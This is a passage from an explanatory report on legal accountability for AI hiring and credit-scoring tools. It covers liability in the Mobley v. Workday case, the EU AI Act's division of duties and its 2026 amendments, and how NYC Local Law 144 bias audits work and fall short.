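| Applicant | Her own history and the rejection | What she puts in her application | She is the one suing |

The model developer could discover that employment gaps lower the score, and the employer could ask the applicant about hers. But the two companies have no contact, and the vendor between them may have no reason to raise the subject. The applicant may not know that software scored her.

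She could still sue the employer without knowing about the other companies. Lawyers quoted by Sellers warn that employers remain liable when a vendor's tool discriminates. But an employer that loses such a case can only stop using the tool, while the vendor or developer could correct it for every customer.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

Cobbe and colleagues do not propose a detailed scheme, but their paper and the rulings in Mobley's case suggest three approaches.

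Courts could hold whoever has control liable, which would give the company best able to fix a fault a reason to do so. Judge Lin's agency ruling does something like this by looking at what the vendor's software does instead of what the vendor calls itself. Similarly, EU data protection law puts the main duties on the "controller" of personal data, and the EU's highest court decides who that is from the facts, whatever the contract says.

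However, control is usually divided. Cobbe and colleagues note that under EU data protection law, a small firm that rents an AI service is likely to be the controller, and the provider merely a "processor" following its instructions. Yet the provider designed the system, and the small firm cannot see inside it. The American rule could also encourage vendors to leave more settings to their customers and then argue, as Workday does, that the customers made the decisions.

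With *shared liability*, the applicant could hold both the vendor and the employer responsible without having to work out before suing which of them caused the problem. EU data protection law already allows for joint controllers, but they must agree how to divide their duties, which is difficult for companies that may not know the other exists. A vendor with enough bargaining power could also use its contract to make the employer cover any compensation. The EU's AI Act divides duties by statute, which leaves less to the contract.

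The remaining approach is a *duty to pass information along the chain*. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could be required to ask customers how they intend to use a service, much as banks must check who their customers are. Companies could also track where data goes after it leaves them. The employer in the example might then learn that gaps in employment lower the score, and the developer might learn that its model was screening job applicants.

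One objection is that asking customers about their plans reveals only the next step or two of the chain. Companies also don't know who will want an account from them later, so they cannot be sure what to keep. A duty to disclose test results might also discourage thorough testing, or encourage companies to test through their lawyers. Maatman and colleagues already advise employers to have legal counsel direct bias testing so that it stays privileged. A law can address this by requiring a separate test whose results are published, as New York City does for some hiring tools.

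A narrower duty would have helped in Mobley's case. If employers had to tell applicants whether software had scored them, and keep a record of it, the two sides could check which of the 15,000 people belong in the collective. To find out whether the scores were biased, someone would still need to combine them with the applicants' ages and the employers' decisions.

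## The EU AI Act: duties divided by law among providers, deployers and authorities

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, gives separate duties to the company that builds an AI system, the organisation that uses it and the authorities that supervise both. It tries to settle in advance questions like what a software vendor owes job applicants, which no court had considered until Derek Mobley sued. Most of the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them.

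The Act's legal category of "high-risk" AI includes systems with a safety function in products such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it, because people wrote its averaging rule themselves.

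### A credit-scoring tool and the parties around it

Suppose the bank that refused a loan to the woman with a score of 540 had bought its scoring tool from a software company. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The table lists their main duties and the powers of the outside bodies, based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

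| Party | What it must or may do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the tool's life, and test it against measures chosen beforehand | 9 |
| Software company | Check the training data for gaps and bias | 10 |
| Software company | Write technical documentation and keep it for 10 years | 11, 18 |
| Software company | Build in automatic logs, and keep any it controls for at least six months | 12, 19 |
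| Software company | Give the bank instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known limits | 13 |
| Software company | Assess the tool, declare that it complies and register it | 43, 47, 49 |
| Software company | Monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | 72, 73 |
| Bank (deployer) | Follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the tool | 26 |
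| Bank | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 26 |
| Bank | Tell applicants that it uses the tool on them | 26 |
| Bank | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 27 |
| Notified body (outside assessor) | Nothing for this tool. For some others, examine the documentation and quality system and issue a certificate | 43, 44 |
| Market surveillance authority | Inspect documents and data, and order the company or bank to correct or withdraw the tool | 74, 79 |
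| Fundamental-rights authority | Obtain documents and request tests | 77 |

The software company has a good deal of discretion, because it must judge for itself whether the risk remaining after its precautions is acceptable, and the tool needs only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Other duties are more concrete. The company must set out in writing the responsibilities of its managers and other staff, which should make it easier to trace a fault when many people have worked on the tool. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, so the company would have to report unlawful discrimination by the tool. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause.

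The loan officer who oversees the tool at the bank must have the competence, training and authority to do so. The software company must design the tool so that the officer can override a score and stays aware of the temptation to trust the tool too much. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so the bank could give the officer four minutes to confirm each score.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes a special rule for banks. A bank meets its duty to monitor the tool by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records.

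Six months is a short time to keep logs, because people can take years to suspect discrimination. Mobley's complaint covers applications going back to 2017. The technical documentation is kept longer, but it describes the tool and not individual decisions. If the bank kept its logs only for the minimum period, someone reviewing the woman's refusal a year later could learn how the model generally worked but perhaps not what had gone into her score.

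The duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private companies are exempt, including an ordinary employer with a hiring tool. A bank that uses AI to assess credit, for example, must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The bank must send the result to the market surveillance authority but does not have to publish it.

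None of these duties clearly covers the mistake that lost the woman her loan, because the data supplier that put the wrong debt on her file is neither the provider nor the deployer of the scoring tool. The bank must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, but that rule suits a dataset better than one person's file. Data protection law would help her more, because it requires personal data to be accurate.

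### What the authorities can see and order

For a bank's credit tool, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It has full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

If the supervisor finds a breach, it must order the company or the bank to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. If they don't, it can ban the tool from the national market. It can also order changes to a tool that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. Australia's Ombudsman had no comparable power over Robodebt. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

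An equality body or other authority that protects fundamental rights cannot issue these orders under the Act. It can obtain documents from the supervisor and, if they don't settle the matter, ask the supervisor to organise a test of the tool. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, and the woman has no right under the Act to see the technical documentation herself, so she depends on a supervisor being willing to investigate.

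### How a user can become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, a distributor or anyone else takes on the provider's duties by doing any of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifying a high-risk system
- changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

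Suppose the bank's staff use a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters. A lending manager starts pasting in applicants' bank statements and asking the chatbot to grade each applicant from A to E. The bank has now given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the bank becomes the provider of a credit-scoring system. It must manage the risks, write the technical documentation and arrange the logging for software it did not build. A distributor that sold the software company's scoring tool under its own brand could also become the provider.

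The bank might also become the provider if it retrains the scoring tool on its own customers' data, since retraining can count as a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or changes its purpose. A supplier could therefore plan for retraining when it first assesses the tool.

The rule puts the duties on whoever decided to use the software in a risky way, so the bank cannot avoid them by claiming to be only a customer. But the bank may not know enough about the chatbot to carry out its new duties. The chatbot's developer must help by supplying adequate documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving the bank technical access for testing. Since the July 2026 amendment, the developer can be fined for refusing.

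But the developer does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One line in its terms of service might be enough. The bank would then have all the provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them, and its only sensible option would be to stop using the chatbot for lending. That may be a good result, provided the bank's managers know that their staff are using the chatbot this way.

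A provider that buys in parts is better placed to get information about them. If the software company built its scoring tool on another company's AI model, the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. This agreement extends what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon by at least one company. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

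### Why most providers assess their own systems

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does this check itself. It checks its own quality system, documentation and development process, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

Even a provider of biometric software, such as facial recognition, can assess its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has approved. For medical devices and similar products, providers follow the procedures in those products' own safety laws, which often involve a notified body too.

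In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and systems such as credit scoring pose different risks. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

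There is a reasonable case for letting providers assess their own systems. An engineer who certifies lifts may not know how to tell whether a credit score disadvantages migrants, and a certificate from an unqualified assessor could give false reassurance, as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt did. Outside assessment also takes time and money, and the provider needs a new one after every substantial modification. A provider that signs its own declaration accepts responsibility for compliance and cannot easily shift the blame to a certifier.

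The software company decides what level of accuracy is appropriate, runs the tests and decides whether the tool has passed. This is the conflict of interest that Raji and colleagues acknowledge in internal audits, and the Act does not require the company to separate its assessors from its product team. Applicants cannot be expected to catch what the company misses, because each sees only their own result, so a supervisor might receive no complaints about a tool that consistently gives one group lower scores.

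Some providers can also decide that their systems are not high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system for an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it would not normally cover credit scoring. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. Since July 2026, the provider no longer has to include a summary of those reasons in the database, although authorities can still request the full assessment.

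A notified body assessing the bank's tool would examine the software company's documents, so it might notice that nobody had measured the error rate for older borrowers. It would not examine the bank's files, so it would probably miss the wrong debt record. Outside assessment would therefore help most with bias in the model. The software company would choose and pay the notified body, as large online platforms do with their yearly auditors. Without outside assessment, much of the oversight depends on supervisors inspecting tools on their own initiative, and in 2026 many countries were late in setting up supervisors.

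### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

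The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A provider that follows an official *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the software company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a credit score, and a supervisor may later disagree. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also late. They were due by February 2, 2026, but Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* still described them as drafts after the amendment came out in July.

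The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. The Commission can issue its own technical specifications instead. The Omnibus also requires it to have supporting measures ready in time and to publish guidance on monitoring after sale by September 2, 2027.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and this could matter longer than the postponement. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If the software company lawfully sells its scoring tool to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same design to other banks in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but systems for private banks have no such deadline.

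The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that were lawful when they launched them. It also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible. Lenders often retrain credit models as the economy changes, so how long their existing models stay exempt may depend on whether supervisors treat retraining as a significant change.

Several of the other changes affect who can find out about a faulty system:

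- **Testing for bias.** Deployers, and not only providers, may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health records to look for bias, if they strictly need to and follow safeguards. A bank could therefore check whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, although the amendment does not oblige it to.
- **Fundamental-rights authorities.** They now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which adds a step. They keep any powers to demand information directly that other laws give them, and their requests are no longer confined to systems for Annex III uses.
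- **The AI Office.** This part of the European Commission now has sole charge of supervising companies that sell AI systems built on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions. If such a company sold the scoring tool, the AI Office would supervise it while the financial supervisor continued to oversee the bank. The AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions on breaches.

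### What a harmed person can use

Once the high-risk duties apply, the bank must tell the woman that it uses the scoring tool on her. Article 86 also entitles her to a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision. She probably cannot use this right before December 2027 because it depends on the high-risk category, although the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86.

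Until then she can rely on data protection law, which gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. The ruling would help the woman because the loan officer simply followed her score.

She may also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority could order the bank or the software company to fix the tool, but the Act gives her no compensation, which she would have to seek under liability law.

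The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, which now include software and AI, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which notes a correction to the original date. Recoverable harm includes psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy.

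Suppose faulty AI software in an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. The patient cannot inspect the software, but under the rule described in Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The court can also presume that the pump was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. A similar rule would probably have been useful to Mobley's lawyers, who could not get the applicant data they wanted from Workday.

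The directive would do little for the refused borrower, because it does not count pure financial loss or discrimination as damage. Most people harmed by a biased hiring or lending tool therefore have no claim under it. It fits AI in physical products much better than the decision systems in Annex III.

The 27 member states also have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German government adopted a draft in December 2025, but the *PLD Implementation Tracker* describes the disclosure duties and the easier burden of proof as particularly challenging for German law. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that a Swedish inquiry left the disclosure rules out of its proposed act because other Swedish laws already deal with disclosure. An injured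 person's access to evidence may therefore still vary between countries.

In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped the borrower more. It covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allows them. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output.

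In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. If the woman suspects that the scoring tool discriminated against her, she can still sue under existing equality or data protection law. But whether she can get the software company's test results will depend largely on her country's rules of evidence.

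## New York City's Local Law 144: compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not use certain tools to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. The EU's AI Act mostly does not require outside testing or public results, but Local Law 144 is much narrower, because the auditor only has to calculate a few statistics about race and sex.

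### Who has to do what

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, if employers use the result to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

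| Party | What it must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or employment agency | Get a yearly audit, publish a summary, and give applicants who live in the city 10 business days' notice | Stop using a tool that does badly |
| Software vendor | Nothing | Arrange an audit or give the auditor data |
| Independent auditor | Calculate how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two | Hold a licence or send the results to the city |
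| DCWP | Enforce the audit and notice requirements | Approve auditors, collect audits or decide discrimination complaints, which go to the city's Commission on Human Rights |

An auditor does not count as independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

The notice to applicants must list the characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rule employers do not have to provide one. An applicant who doesn't want software to score her may therefore have to look for a job elsewhere.

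The law gives vendors no duties, largely because the city can regulate employers that hire in New York but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes the employer responsible for ensuring that an audit is done. The law does not settle whether a vendor is liable for discrimination, the issue in Mobley's lawsuit against Workday.

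Mobley would not have learned much about his age claim from an audit under this law, because the law does not require auditors to measure the effects of age or disability. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite, since those people have not applied for a specific job. Workday's Fetch feature might therefore fall outside it.

### The impact ratio

If a tool selects people for the next stage, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. The *impact ratio* compares this with the rate for the group that does best:

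impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 120 men and 36 of 90 women, the selection rates are 50 percent and 40 percent. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses a *scoring rate*, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the median for this reason and recommend measuring disparities at every level of the scores.

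Auditors must also calculate results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which can reveal a disparity that the separate figures understate. DCWP's rule gives the example of a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination above 0.8 or accept a justification for a ratio below it. Local Law 144 requires the same kind of calculation but sets no passing score. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33, keep using the tool and comply with this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

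Ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's numbers. But this hides much of what happens to small minorities. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that published reports omitted a fifth of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups.

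### How pooling data can hide a problem

Auditors normally have to use records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed records or has never used the tool before.

In this example, two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
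|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 (50%) | 520 of 1,100 (47.3%) | 0.95 |

Employer B contributed its data, so it may publish the pooled ratio of 0.95 and leave out its own ratio of 0.40. A woman applying to B would see a reassuring number that mostly describes another company. The two employers could get such different results from the same tool if they set different cut-off scores or hire for different jobs. DCWP does not require pooled data to come from similar positions.

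It makes sense to allow pooling because a small employer may have too few applicants for useful statistics, and a pooled audit can give a better picture of the tool in general. But the employer could still publish its own figures beside the pooled ones, with a warning if the numbers are small.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit. They also found that different employers, apparently including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, had reported identical results for tools sold by HireVue. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates, in which case they would not break the rules.

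If there is too little real data, an auditor may use *test data*, for which DCWP has set no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, such an audit will produce ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is, because random numbers don't favour any group.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

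In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, they found reports from 14 and notices from 12.

The sample consisted mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

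Even so, it would be wrong to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Under DCWP's rule, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment.

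The same software can therefore be covered at one company but not at another. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score half the weight and splits the rest equally between a skills test and a manager's rating. It seems not to apply if the score and the manager's rating have equal weight and the score never overrules the manager. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

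Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. They can count the employers that have complied, but not those that have failed to. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit where few people would find it, or decided to keep the results private. Only some of these would be violations. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

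*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, traces how the definition became so narrow, using interviews with 16 auditors and other experts and 46 public comments on the draft rule. Software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted DCWP to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt, but DCWP kept the words.

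Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would make it much easier to check which tools the law covers. But it would also remove a possible benefit of the current definition, which gives employers a reason to rely less on scores.

### Why publishing a bad result may be riskier than publishing none

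Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, but Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had removed its report before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York.

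Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence they would otherwise struggle to obtain. Mobley's lawyers have spent years seeking comparable data about Workday's customers.

An employer that withholds its audit result faces a fine of at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether each tool or applicant also counts separately. They argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. The federal settlement they cite was smaller, at $365,000, but a class action with thousands of members could easily cost more than the fine.

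An employer's decision whether to publish its audit also depends on the chance of being caught if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer sees a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine if it publishes nothing, which is an expected cost of $5,475. If it publishes a bad ratio, it expects the chance of a $5 million lawsuit to rise by one percentage point, which is an expected cost of $50,000. An employer that reasoned this way would not publish the audit.

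A legal "safe harbor" could protect employers from lawsuits over what they disclose, but it would also take a remedy away from the applicants the law is supposed to help. Gerchick and colleagues instead propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. Employers could then no longer see the result before deciding whether to disclose it.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, partly because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent, and the earlier study's reports contained about 30 ratios each. The two studies also cover different sets of reports.

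### What the auditors had to work with

The law makes employers responsible for getting an audit, but vendors often hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to release it, citing trade secrets or sensitive information, and that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "aggressive with the vendor" to get enough data for a proper audit.

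Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that give excellent results. DCWP allows an audit to cover a limited period or region, although the published summary should explain why.

The interviews also raised doubts about how independent some auditors were. Some employers had asked another department of their own company to do an early audit, although DCWP's rule excludes an employer's own staff from serving as auditors. Others hired firms that also sold them advice. Some auditors thought this improved the work, because a client with better records is easier to audit. Others objected that an auditor should not help design what they will later judge, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

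The interviews took place between July and December 2023, when everyone was new to the law, so some of these problems may have eased since. But Gerchick and colleagues found serious gaps in later audits too. In 83 percent of the audits they studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. DCWP forbids auditors to guess these details, for example from names, but auditors said it happened. One client with no records of applicants' sex had assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

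Missing information can greatly change the result. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. But suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30 percent and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63 percent, well above the men's 50 percent.

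If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and the backgrounds of *x* other applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to the audits that disclosed enough information and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, since it puts every unknown applicant in the same group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

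Some audits also had basic errors or omissions. More than half reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor uses the most-selected group for comparison, as the rule requires. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently on which groups to include in the comparison. In 86 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

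Companies have sometimes overstated what an audit proved. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features. The version it published omitted the number of applicants in each group, and even with those numbers, a few ratios for race and sex could not have shown that the features were free of all bias.

### The case for the law

The published audits are poor, but without the law most of them would probably not be public. Workday's own bias tests remain privileged, whereas an employer that follows Local Law 144 must publish at least a summary. Gerchick and colleagues turned these summaries into an open dataset, and they could criticise the use of random scores because the law had made it public.

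Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers measure what their hiring tools do and ask whether they need them. They have a little evidence for this from one employer, which told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Some of the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues had seen similar effects. One said that when clients documented their AI system, staff across the company felt entitled to a say in how it was used. Another saw the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better.

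The law has also given auditors work and experience. EU legislators limited outside assessment in the AI Act partly because few certifiers had experience with such systems. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 organisations that had audited hiring tools for New York employers. These organisations vary in quality, but a later law could set higher standards for them.

Nobody knows whether discrimination has fallen. If employers stop using the software, human recruiters do more of the screening, and they may be more or less biased than the software. Employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human decisions, so an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether she would do better with a person. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers report on both human and software decisions.

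### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints. It asks complainants for details of the job, the name and type of tool, and the suspected violation. But an applicant whose employer never gave notice is unlikely to know that a tool scored her, so employers that fail to give notice are less likely to face a complaint.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DCWP staff had not used their own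 enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints and information. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, so a lack of complaints would not have shown that employers were complying.

The 17 cases were potential violations by companies that had published something, so they don't show how many other companies needed an audit and had none. Still, the comparison shows that DCWP could have found more problems by reading employers' websites carefully. Wright and colleagues argue that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but it would not need special power to read those websites.

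DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, and to train those staff and give them written procedures. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could help with null compliance, because staff could ask how much weight an employer gives a score instead of accepting the employer's claim to be exempt. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

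The rule did not change in the months after the Comptroller's audit. In late July 2026, the city's official rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the version that took effect on July 5, 2023. In late August, DCWP's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not amend Local Law 144.

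DCWP has become more active in other areas. In October 2026 it proposed a rule on customer-service chatbots that would require businesses to let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, whose department has more money and staff than before. It is unclear how much of this effort will go to hiring tools.

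Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Local Law 144 has no such prohibition, so a New York employer can comply with it even if the audit results it publishes are evidence that its tool may discriminate.

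## The Digital Services Act: platforms that choose and pay their own auditors

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they are complying with it. The auditors check dozens of duties, including the duty to properly assess the harm a service could do to society. Their job is much wider than that of the auditors who calculate hiring statistics for New York employers.

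The rules apply to services that about 10 percent of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission's list of companies includes Meta, Google, TikTok, X and AliExpress, and the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A new service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor then has a year to finish. ChatGPT's first audit report should therefore be ready around the end of 2027.

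Article 34 of the DSA requires these companies to look for *systemic risks*, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, fundamental rights or children's wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Each company writes its own risk assessment and supplies its own figures, which outsiders have often distrusted. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes sustained calls for a way to verify platforms' data, and the yearly audit is meant to provide one.

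### Who may audit, and what the opinions mean

Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires the auditor to have expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. It also sets conditions for independence:

- The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
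- It cannot audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row.
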